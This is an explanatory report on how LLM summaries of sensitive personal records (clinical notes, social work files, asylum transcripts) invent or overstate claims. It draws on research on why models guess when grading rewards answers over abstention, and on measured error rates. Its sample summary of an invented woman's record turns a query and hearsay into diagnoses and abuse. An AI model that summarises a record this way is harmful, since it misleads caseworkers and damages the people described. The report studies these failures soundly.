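# Hallucination and Overgeneralisation in AI-Written Summaries of Sensitive Personal Histories, and Whether Retrieval and Citations Make Them Traceable

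## What these summaries are and how they can go wrong

Hospitals, therapists, social work departments and immigration authorities keep written accounts of people's lives, such as clinical notes, letters, assessments and interview transcripts. This report calls these original papers, in whatever form, the *source record*. Staff now use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT, to summarise them. A summary saves reading time, and the next person to deal with the case may act on it without opening the source record. The model sometimes adds a claim about the person that is not in the source record. It also sometimes takes a remark that somebody made once, in doubt or in anger, and states it as an established part of the person's history. Developers have tried to limit both problems by having software search the source record before the model writes, and by attaching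 a citation to each statement so that readers can check it.

### Who has them written

Doctors have taken up AI summaries quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of US physicians reported using AI to summarise patients' charts, up from 12% in 2024. The same share used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Psychiatrists use AI less. More than 2,000 psychiatrists in the United States and Canada answered the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026). Most did not use AI in their practice, and the most common use was note-taking, at 26%.

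Psychologists use AI to outline clinical notes, summarise information and find themes across records, according to *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, by the Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB). Finding themes is risky because a theme is a broader claim than any single entry. It is less clear how often this work involves real patients' files. In an October 2025 survey of 528 psychologists by the National Register of Health Service Psychologists, 13.3% of those who used AI said they had entered protected health information, the American legal term for identifiable patient data.

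In British social work, the usual product is a transcription tool that can also summarise. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, writes that one such tool was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body where Parker works, studied the tools in 17 authorities, where some social workers wanted only the transcript and others also used the summaries. *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, from the regulator Social Work England, also lists transcription and generated case records among the most common AI tools. Some products deliver a document already in the format of the authority's own systems, as the Institute's *Transcribing trust* notes, so very little separates a draft from the official file.

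Asylum casework has the longest single documents. Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, built a tool that summarises them for the officials who decide claims. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported in October 2026 that every asylum caseworker had had the tool since April. It runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and nobody tells claimants when AI has summarised their case. Norris (2026), the minister who answered for the tool in Parliament, called it an aid to casework in *Asylum* and said that decision-makers must still read all the evidence.

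### How a model produces a summary

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, then adds one of the likelier ones. For a summary, that text includes an instruction and the source record. *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* attributes the probabilities to statistical correlations in very large collections of text.

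*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) puts this in symbols. Given a record D, a model with fixed parameters θ tends to produce a summary S for which P(S | D; θ), the probability of the summary given the record, is high. A probable summary can still contain statements for which D offers no evidence. *AgenticSum* therefore adds a separate score, E(s, D), which measures from 0 to 1 how far the record supports a particular stretch s of the summary. A language model also assigns this score.

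The record reaches the model by one of two routes. In the first, an *AI scribe* records and transcribes a conversation, then drafts a note from the transcript for the professional to correct and sign. The professional was in the room, so they can check the draft against their memory. Lizarazo Jimenez, Claros and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, for instance, had five freely available models summarise transcripts of 72 consultations about an irregular heartbeat.

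The alternative is to condense an existing record, perhaps years of entries by dozens of people, for a reader who may never have met the person. Piya and Beheshti describe such records as containing template text, sections that staff copied from earlier notes, broken timelines and local shorthand. Few readers can check such a summary from memory. A note that a scribe drafts this year also becomes an entry in the record that another tool condenses next year.

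### Hallucination, overgeneralisation and omission

A *hallucination* is a statement in a summary that the source record contradicts or does not support. Much of the vocabulary comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), which separates intrinsic hallucinations, made by misusing material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which have no basis in it. In its example, several systems summarised the same news article. One produced the phrase "Former London mayoral candidate" and another "Former London mayor", both of which reused terms from the article but misrepresented it. A third added the name "Nigel", which was not in the text. The reference summary, used as the standard of comparison, also contained an extrinsic hallucination, the year 2016. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations under this definition.

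*Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* reports the criticism that the word "hallucination" likens software to a perceiving mind. It cites Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who in 2024 proposed "bullshit" as a better term, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that disregards accuracy.

Medical researchers also use the word "hallucination" for several different things. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, apply it to output that is factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, where the error could alter a clinical decision. This definition suits a question about a drug dose but is little use for a life history, because no guideline or textbook can settle whether a particular woman drank heavily in 2019. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language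 models for health and medicine* divides hallucination into seven categories, from outdated medical facts to fabricated references. The category closest to errors in summaries of personal histories is "neglect, distortion or fabrication of provided context". A hallucination rate from a study of medical question-answering therefore cannot stand in for the rate in summaries of a person's file.

An *overgeneralisation* is a statement that has some basis in the record but is wider, more certain, more lasting or more current than that basis supports. Overgeneralisations are harder to catch than plain inventions because a reader who checks the record will find some support for them.

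*Omission* means that the summary leaves out something important. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, limits the term to missing information that was in the reference text and is needed for safe care. The review *Large language models in healthcare* points out that leaving out a contraindication (a reason not to give a patient some treatment) may do as much harm as inventing a fact. In personal histories, the omitted details are often small, such as a date, a denial or a question mark, and their loss is frequently what turns a fair report into an overgeneralisation.

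*Faithfulness* is how well a summary agrees with its source record. Researchers measure it by breaking the summary into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements they can check separately, and comparing each with the record.

### An invented example

The four entries below make up the entire record of an invented woman. PTSD stands for post-traumatic stress disorder.

| Entry | Date and author | Text |
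|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2014, general practitioner (GP) | Low mood after a bereavement, resolved in two months |
| 2 | 2019, emergency triage | Partner says she "drinks a lot"; she denies it |
| 3 | 2021, counsellor | "Difficult childhood", did not elaborate |
| 4 | 2023, nurse | "?PTSD, refer" (no later entry) |

Suppose that a model summarises this record, with citations, as follows:

> Low mood after a bereavement in 2014 (entry 1); history of alcohol misuse (entry 2), childhood abuse (entry 3) and PTSD (entry 4).

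The bereavement claim is accurate but leaves out that the low mood lifted within two months, so a reader may mistake the episode for the start of a long psychiatric history.

"History of alcohol misuse" overgeneralises the record and leaves part of it out. The summary doesn't say that the remark about her drinking came from her partner. It changes "drinks a lot", a vague phrase, to "misuse", which reads as a professional's judgement, and it turns one evening in an emergency department into a "history". It also omits her denial, which is in the same line of the record.

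"Childhood abuse" is best classed as a hallucination, because no entry mentions abuse. The record does refer to a difficult childhood, but that can mean poverty, a parent's illness, constant moves or a death in the family, and the counsellor recorded that she did not elaborate.

The summary leaves out the question mark before "PTSD", which in clinical shorthand means that the writer suspects the diagnosis. The nurse wanted somebody to assess the woman, and the record doesn't show whether anyone did. The summary turns the nurse's suspicion into a diagnosis, and because it gives no date, the diagnosis looks current.

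A faithful version would read:

> In 2014 she had low mood after a bereavement, which resolved in two months (entry 1). In 2019 her partner told emergency triage staff that she "drinks a lot"; she denied it (entry 2). In 2021 a counsellor noted a "difficult childhood", on which she did not elaborate (entry 3). In 2023 a nurse queried PTSD and planned a referral; the record does not show whether an assessment followed (entry 4).

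The closing words are an *abstention*, a statement, given in place of an answer, that the record does not settle a point. This version is about three times as long as the faulty one and longer than the record itself. The length hardly matters for four entries, but in a file of several hundred, the need to shorten the summary creates pressure to cut the words that keep each claim accurate by stating who said it, when, and how sure they were.

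### Where inference ends

A summary can include a claim that the record doesn't state and still be accurate. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Beyond Literal Summarization* about SOAP notes, a standard clinical format that sets out the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. They sort claims into five tiers. Direct statements, paraphrases (including replacing a drug's trade name with its generic name) and reasonable medical inferences count as supported. For example, if a patient describes burning stomach pain and takes antacids, the note can fairly list "likely" peptic ulcer disease. Claims with no inferential basis count as hallucinations, as do contradictions, such as recording an alcohol-related problem for a patient who denies drinking alcohol.

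They then had an LLM judge, a language model that grades text, assess notes from 100 consultations under two sets of instructions. When told to accept only explicit statements, the judge marked 35.2% of claims as hallucinated. When allowed to accept paraphrase and reasonable inference and to consult medical dictionaries, it marked 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. So about three quarters of the apparent errors came from the stricter definition of hallucination. The team works for Augnito, a company that sells clinical documentation software and benefits from the lower figure. The similar averages also do not show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims.

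The argument is sound for stomach pain, where medical knowledge supports inferring a likely cause from a symptom. It works poorly for a life history, because nothing comparable supports inferring abuse from "difficult childhood". A trained clinician might still find that inference plausible, and a judge instructed to accept reasonable inferences could accept it. The stricter standard is safer for claims about what happened to someone or what someone did.

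### Faithful and false

A summary can match its record exactly and still be wrong about the person, because the record can be wrong. The partner may have exaggerated, or the triage nurse may have misheard. AI tools also add errors to records. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found that a medical letter recorded drug use that had never happened. A later summary that repeated this would be faithful to the letter but wrong about the patient.

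A summary can also be unfaithful to its source but correct. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses the term "factual hallucination" for correct content that is missing from the source, and suggests that it could even improve a summary. That may be true of a news digest. But if the invented woman really did have PTSD, the faulty summary would be right by luck, and its reader couldn't distinguish the lucky guess from something the record supported. Researchers nonetheless usually measure faithfulness, because they have the record to compare with and seldom have the facts of the person's life.

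### Why personal histories are fragile material

A hospital may measure a patient's blood pressure at every visit, so a wrong reading stands out against the others. But a remark about childhood may be recorded only once in twenty years, which leaves nothing to compare it with. Copying makes this worse. If staff paste the 2019 triage line into six later notes, a reader or a model will find seven mentions of heavy drinking that all come from one sentence by one person.

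That sentence was hearsay, and she disputed it. Partners sometimes see what a patient hides, and sometimes have their own motives for what they say. A summary has to include both accounts because it can't establish which is true. *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* (Bahamonde, 2026) makes the related point that unverified does not mean false. Deleting the partner's remark would also be a mistake, since it might be the only sign of a real problem.

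Diagnoses can also go out of date. The woman's low mood in 2014 was over by the end of that year at the latest, unless her bereavement fell in the year's last weeks, but an undated "history of low mood" would stay on her record indefinitely. Missing information is easy to misread in either direction. She did not elaborate on her childhood, which neither confirms abuse nor rules it out. The missing entry after 2023 might mean that no one made the referral, that she did not attend, or that a clinic assessed her but its letter never arrived.

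Leaving such matters out would make summaries safer but much less useful. The ten patients whom Lizarazo Jimenez and colleagues interviewed wanted summaries to cover recent trauma, loss, caring duties and the people who support them. The consultations in that study each contained between 0 and 16 personal statements of this kind, so there will sometimes be nothing to put under a template's heading for life events.

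### Retrieval, citations and traceability

*Grounding* means making a model write from supplied sources rather than from what it learned in training. The usual method for long records is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Software splits the record into labelled passages of about a paragraph each and indexes them, commonly by converting each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search step converts a query in the same way and selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Since a summary answers no single question, the queries may come from the headings of a template, such as "alcohol use" or "mental health". The software puts the selected passages and their labels in the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and the model writes from them, citing a label after each claim.

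On the invented record, a search for "alcohol use" should find entry 2, but if the splitting step cut that entry in half, the model might receive the partner's remark without the denial. A search for "PTSD" should find entry 4, but no search can find the assessment that is not on file, because a search returns only text in the record. *Large language models in healthcare* found RAG to be the most frequently proposed remedy for hallucination, but warns that it fails when the sources are incomplete, outdated or irrelevant, and personal histories are very often incomplete and outdated.

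Citations are mainly meant to provide *traceability*, which is a reader's ability to find the passage each claim is based on and judge whether it supports the claim. A traceable claim has to pass three tests.

- **Naming:** the claim comes with a source.
- **Support:** the source bears the claim out.
- **Checking:** a reader can get to the source and compare.

The summaries from the asylum tool in the Home Office pilot gave no references to the transcript. The designers had left them out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said the tool saved them little time as a result. In the faulty summary of the invented record, every claim cites an entry that exists, but three of the four claims are not supported by the entries they cite. Checking a claim also depends on things outside the text: whether the label opens the passage itself or only a 40-page file, whether the reader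 has access to the system that holds the triage note, and whether the reader has a few minutes to spare. Even when entry 2 can be checked, this helps the woman only if somebody checks it.

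## Why language models fill gaps in a thin record

The faulty summary of the invented record turned "?PTSD" into PTSD and a "difficult childhood" into abuse. The best-developed theory of why models add such things comes from research on factual questions, not summaries. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, gives two causes. The first stage of training makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing over admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument and tested part of it on commercial models. Both papers use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, so the term covers statements that are untrue, not statements that merely depart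 from a source record.

### Errors from the first stage of training

In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show why training on text without errors doesn't produce a model without errors. They compare generating a valid statement with classifying a given statement as valid or false. Any language model can serve as a crude classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and one can count those above some threshold as valid.

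Suppose there are |V| valid statements and |E| plausible but false ones. The classification test draws half its examples from the training text and half at random from the false statements, and the threshold is a probability of 1/|E|. Write G for the probability that the model generates a false statement and C for its error rate on the classification test. Then

> G ≥ 2C − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the gap were large, simply rescaling the probabilities could improve the model's predictions.

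The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classification can fail. If a false statement lands above the threshold, the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice its weight in the test. If a valid statement lands below the threshold, the argument depends on calibration. A well-calibrated model gives the low-rated statements about as much total probability as they have in the training text. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest goes to false ones.

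For a question about someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The minimum rate of false answers is twice the model's misclassification rate, minus the ratio of valid to wrong responses (here about half a percentage point) and a term for calibration error. A well-calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of test examples will therefore give false answers at least 19% of the time.

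Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern. Spelling does, and a model can learn it from examples, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the *singleton rate* s, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others, and in the same way a large number of facts seen once indicates a large number never seen at all. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

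> G ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In the papers' example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. That figure is an approximation for a very large number of examples. With a hundred million examples, the correction for sample size is about 1.5 percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. With one million, the correction is nearly 12 points, and the minimum is less than 8%. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely supported the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

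Neither bound makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise returns "I don't know" never hallucinates. Developers also train models further before release, and this *post-training* can move a model away from the calibration the bounds depend on, so the bounds alone do not explain why released models still guess.

### How grading rewards a guess

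Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

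"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) proposes that each question should state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is above zero only when p is above 75%.

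| Chance that the answer is right | Average score if errors cost nothing | Average score if errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Suppose 60% of patients with an entry such as "?PTSD, refer" turn out to have PTSD. A model that always answers "PTSD" for such entries would average 0.6 points per answer under ordinary grading and -0.6 under the stricter rule.

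The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone. If each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts a point, GPT-5-mini ranks first, with about −5 points per hundred questions compared with about −56 for o4-mini.

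In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran the same questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple remedy in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The remedy cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error lost a point. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the penalty for errors, the remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without it, the models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, the score for always answering "I don't know".

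This experiment shows that whether a remedy looks worth adopting can depend on the scoring rule. It doesn't show that accuracy scores caused the guessing. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts. A social worker asking for a summary, for example, wouldn't normally specify how confident the model must be before it includes a diagnosis.

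### From factual questions to a person's file

A summary differs from a quiz because the source record is in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala's original theory (2024) did not include prompts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it also lacks the ordinary notion of truth and defines a fact as whatever belongs to the kind of documents on which the model trained. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, so almost every sentence in an accurate summary of a private file would count as a hallucination.

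The 2025 version adds prompts, so one can treat the record as the prompt and the statements that fit it as the valid responses. The first inequality still holds. The argument from singletons doesn't apply to facts in the record, because it assumes that nothing in the prompt reveals the right answer. If the record gives the date of an event as 2014, the model can copy it, however rare the event.

Models still make mistakes about information in front of them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled out the word and arrived at 1. The researchers attribute such mistakes to a model poorly suited to the task, since language models process tokens rather than single letters. Misread dates and dropped denials seem more like this kind of error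 than like the birthday problem. If so, they should become rarer as models improve.

A gap in the record is much closer to an unlisted birthday. The invented woman's file does not record whether she attended an assessment after 2023, so even a model that read better could not find the answer there. The incentive to guess applies fully here, and Kalai and colleagues note that it also applies when a model searches for an answer and finds none.

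But a model writing a summary has not been asked about the assessment, so it can leave the matter out or report the doubt itself, whereas a quiz question about a date allows only a date or "I don't know". "A nurse queried PTSD" is completely accurate without being an abstention. The scoring rule has no category for such a statement, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that hedging and leaving out details fall outside its three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know".

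For longer texts, the theory counts a response with one or more falsehoods as a single error, so even a low error rate per claim can produce a high share of faulty summaries. If a summary makes 20 claims, and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, about a third of such summaries will contain at least one error. Nobody appears to have tested whether the singleton rate, or how a model was graded during development, predicts how much it invents about a real person.

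### Pressures in the summarising task

Piya and Beheshti offer another explanation, "prior-driven" generation, in which patterns a model learned in training outweigh the text it is summarising. They expect this mostly where the input is vague or incomplete, but say it can happen even when the document contains the relevant information. In psychiatric writing, for example, the words "difficult childhood" may often come shortly before a mention of abuse. A model trained on such writing would give "abuse" a high probability after those words, and the phrase "did not elaborate" in the record might not lower it enough. The resulting summary would sound right to a clinician because it fits the usual pattern. *Beyond Literal Summarization* notes that newer models tend to produce plausible but unverifiable content where older ones produced outright fabrications. Both papers take these points from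 earlier research and do not test them on personal histories.

The format of the document can add to the problem. Many summaries follow a template with fixed headings, such as "Substance use" or "Significant life events", and the model has to put something under each one. In finished documents, headings are usually followed by content, so content is the more likely continuation even when the record contains none. An explicit instruction to write "not recorded" should help, since it makes those words a probable continuation too. This account follows from how models generate text, but no experiment has tested it directly. Such an experiment would give a model the same thin records with and without compulsory headings and count the invented details.

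Shortening a record tends to remove qualifiers because a sentence is still grammatical and easy to read without them. Reducing "Her partner says she drinks a lot, which she denies" to "drinks heavily" removes eight words, along with the source of the claim and her denial.

Human writers do the same, and their notes often serve as the standard for judging models. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared clinicians' notes in two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection (53 notes) and 7.1 in the other (45 notes). Missing facts were the most common kind, followed by plain errors and then by "hardened uncertainty", as when a doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise) and the note recorded a definite diagnosis. If a developer scores a model by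 how closely its notes match these, keeping the doctor's "I think" does not raise the model's score and may lower it. That would be a version of the grading problem specific to summaries, though the study did not train any models to test this.

A summariser also has to work out when things happened, what was denied, who said what, and whether one event led to another. This mostly takes reasoning rather than medical knowledge, and some evidence suggests that models are weaker at reasoning. Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven medical tasks. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for models with special medical training. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering reduced hallucinations in most comparisons. Physicians traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning.

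The project also had physicians annotate what models wrote about published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. In one example, a physician marked an "irregular pulse" that a model had wrongly reported among a patient's emergency department findings.

A causal error in a summary of the invented record would be to write that the woman developed PTSD after her bereavement. The file mentions both, nine years apart, but nothing in it connects them. Still, the physicians' percentages describe the causes of errors in medical tasks, not the share of summaries with a wrong date or an unfounded link. Published case reports are also far more orderly than a social work file, in which one reporter may contradict another and half the dates may be missing.

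### Experiments with missing or unclear information

The most direct way to study gap-filling is to give a model less information and see what it does. The mental health study closest to this question, *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), varied how people described their problems. It built 2,075 inquiries from combinations of a user's background, topic, circumstances and emotional tone. GPT-4o worded each combination as a first-person question, and Llama 3.3, a freely available model, answered it. Three annotators checked every answer and found hallucinations in 6.5% and omissions in 13.2%. Hallucinations were most common in answers about medication (10.9%), while 36.2% of answers about crisis and suicide left out something important.

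To find out why, the researchers paired failures with successful answers to similar inquiries. Once the other elements matched, the wording of the circumstances made a significant difference, but background, topic and tone did not. The paper's abstract also names tone as a risk factor, but this comparison does not support that. Inquiries that led to hallucinations were longer, at 21.9 words against 17.1, and harder to read. GPT-4o then compared failures with their closest successful neighbours and rated possible triggers from 0 to 3. For hallucinations, ambiguity averaged 2.77 and missing clinical details 2.65, while contradiction scored very low. One example was the bare question "How long does depression last?"

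These ratings fit the idea that models fill in what a prompt leaves open, but they cover only the 61 of 134 hallucinations that had a close enough neighbour. The study also tested answers rather than summaries, and it defined hallucinations as incorrect clinical content or made-up resources, not inventions about someone's past.

In *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, Gonehal, Wen and Novey gave four models identical prompts about 119 lung cancer cases, once with the evidence on each case and once without. An LLM judge then checked the responses for unsupported claims. Without the evidence, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash made unsupported claims in 91.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 64.8%, while GPT-5.4 mini often declined to answer.

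Their index is the fraction of unsupported output that disappears when the model is given the evidence. A model that makes 50 unsupported claims without evidence and 10 with it would score 0.8. The four models ranged from 0.336 to 0.984. A low score may mean that the model refused to answer without evidence, which leaves few unsupported claims to remove, or that it writes much the same things with or without the evidence. The researchers distinguish these cases by measuring how similar the two outputs are in meaning. For GPT-5.4 mini, the overlap was 3.2%, which points to refusal.

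Reuse of the same content is the more worrying pattern for personal histories, because the summary would then describe a typical patient instead of the one in the file. A similar comparison would be easy to run on social work or asylum records. However, the comparison removes a whole file, and most real gaps are smaller. The woman's record, for example, has an entry about PTSD and lacks only what came after it.

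*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed either the right answer or the background needed to choose it from multiple-choice medical questions. It added an option stating that no listed answer was correct or that there was not enough information, and instructed the model to select it if appropriate. In a separate open-ended test, a response passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. How safe the models appeared depended on whether they were graded by human raters or by a judge from the same company as the model. The multiple-choice design makes abstention fairly easy because the prompt offers it as an option, which a request to summarise a file seldom does.

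A smaller deletion in real clinical text gave a clearer result. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) tested whether models could work out how events in clinical notes relate in time. In 421 notes, the researchers replaced a time cue with a marker showing that something was missing. The LLM still answered 78.6% of the time with the cue masked, compared with 85.3% when the notes were intact, but the share of its answers that were right fell from 78.0% to 48.3%. Wrong answers rose from about 19% to about 41% of all 421 notes.

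BERT, a much smaller and older type of language model, behaved very differently. On a separate set of 61 notes, it answered 96.7% when they were intact and none when they contained the marker. However, it may only have reacted to the marker. In another 89 notes, the researchers left the text, including the evidence, intact but added a sentence saying that information was missing. BERT had answered all 89 before the change, 84.3% of them correctly, but answered only three afterwards.

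Files about people rarely carry such notices. When a clinic's letter never arrives, the record continues with the next entry or stops. A model that abstains only when the text marks a gap would miss most of the gaps in a personal history, and the LLM in this experiment usually answered even when the marker was present.

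## Error counts from controlled tests of record summaries

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who report such tests. Models differ in accuracy, but much of the range comes from differences in what researchers count as one case and what they accept as supported. Nearly all the counts come from medicine. Many are based on consultations performed by actors or records that doctors made up, partly to protect patients' privacy.

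### Sentences, claims and whole summaries

The faulty summary of the invented woman's record contains four claims in one sentence, about bereavement, alcohol, abuse and PTSD. Only "childhood abuse" is an outright hallucination, so the hallucination rate is 25% per claim but 100% per sentence or per summary. Giving each claim its own sentence would cut the per-sentence rate to 25% without making the summary more accurate.

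*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest hand counts of errors. The team was testing prompts for its own note-writing product. It ran 25 mock primary care consultations through 18 set-ups using the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They marked 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) as hallucinated. Of those, 84 (44%) were major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

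*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports how many summaries contained each type of error. The study used 100 real visits, chosen at random, to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, condensed the doctor's note on each visit from about 800 words to about 235. Two trainee emergency doctors checked each summary. They found at least one hallucination in 42% of the summaries, a relevant omission in 47% and a statement that contradicted the note in 10%. A third of GPT-4's summaries had no errors, compared with 10% of those by GPT-3.5, an older model.

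Set beside 1.47%, the 42% suggests that GPT-4 did nearly thirty times worse in San Francisco. Most of the gap disappears once both figures describe whole documents. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that a summary of n sentences contains at least one is

> 1 − (1 − 0.0147)ⁿ

The chance of at least one hallucination is 36% in a note of 30 sentences, roughly the average length of the notes that Asgari and colleagues checked. It is 14% for ten sentences and 77% for a hundred. The chance of at least one major hallucination in 30 sentences is about 18%.

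Assuming independence probably makes these figures too high, because hallucinations cluster. In one of the 18 set-ups, GPT-4 broke the transcript into short facts and wrote the note from those. Its 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. Even if all 25 contained at least one and the other 137 hallucinations were each in a separate note, only 162 of the 450 notes would have been affected. That maximum also happens to be 36%, and the real share was probably lower. The two studies also define hallucination differently, since Asgari and colleagues included contradictions of the source, which Williams and colleagues put in a separate category.

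Other researchers have counted errors in other units. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes and counted errors per consultation. Deschepper (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, asked 31 Flemish clinicians 33 questions about the content of each summary, such as whether the admission date was correct. The source letters were real, but doctors had altered them to disguise the patients.

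| Study | Model or product | Material | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 450 notes on 25 mock consultations | Sentence | Hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences; 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 100 real emergency visits | Summary | 42% with hallucinations; 47% with omissions |
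| Draper and colleagues | Seven scribes (August 2024 to January 2025) | 8 acted consultations | Consultation | Median of 0–1 hallucinations and 1–6 omissions, depending on the product |
| Deschepper | GPT-4o (2024 model, tested in 2025) | 30 disguised discharge letters | Question about content | 78% of answers favourable; missing information the most common fault |

These four results cannot be ranked from best to worst. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, replaced its single hallucination rate with counts of invented entries, sorted by severity. Its researchers point out that a single rate can't show whether it is based on a few errors or many. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports hallucinations in 41 of 356 drafts (11.5%) produced in live use. Like the 42% from San Francisco, this is a rate per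 note, but the two studies used different material.

### Which errors matter most

Asgari and colleagues report an omission rate of 3.45%, measured as a share of all 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, including small talk. Their hallucination rate uses a different denominator. The reviewers found almost four omitted sentences per note and fewer than one hallucinated sentence for every two notes.

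They classed 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions as major, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true per error, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. Draper and colleagues found the same pattern. Doctors rated 18.8% of the scribes' hallucinations and 5.3% of their omissions as severe, but omissions accounted for 60% of all severe errors.

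Of the 191 hallucinated sentences, 82 were fabrications, 56 denied or contradicted something said in the consultation, 33 mixed up the context, and 20 invented a causal link. One note described a patient's chest pain as "possibly stress related", although the doctor had not linked it to stress. Draper and colleagues give an example of another kind of hallucination, writing "no chest pain" when nobody had mentioned chest pain. An invented denial could be serious in a personal history, because a later reader may assume that "no history of self-harm" was the answer to a question and not ask again.

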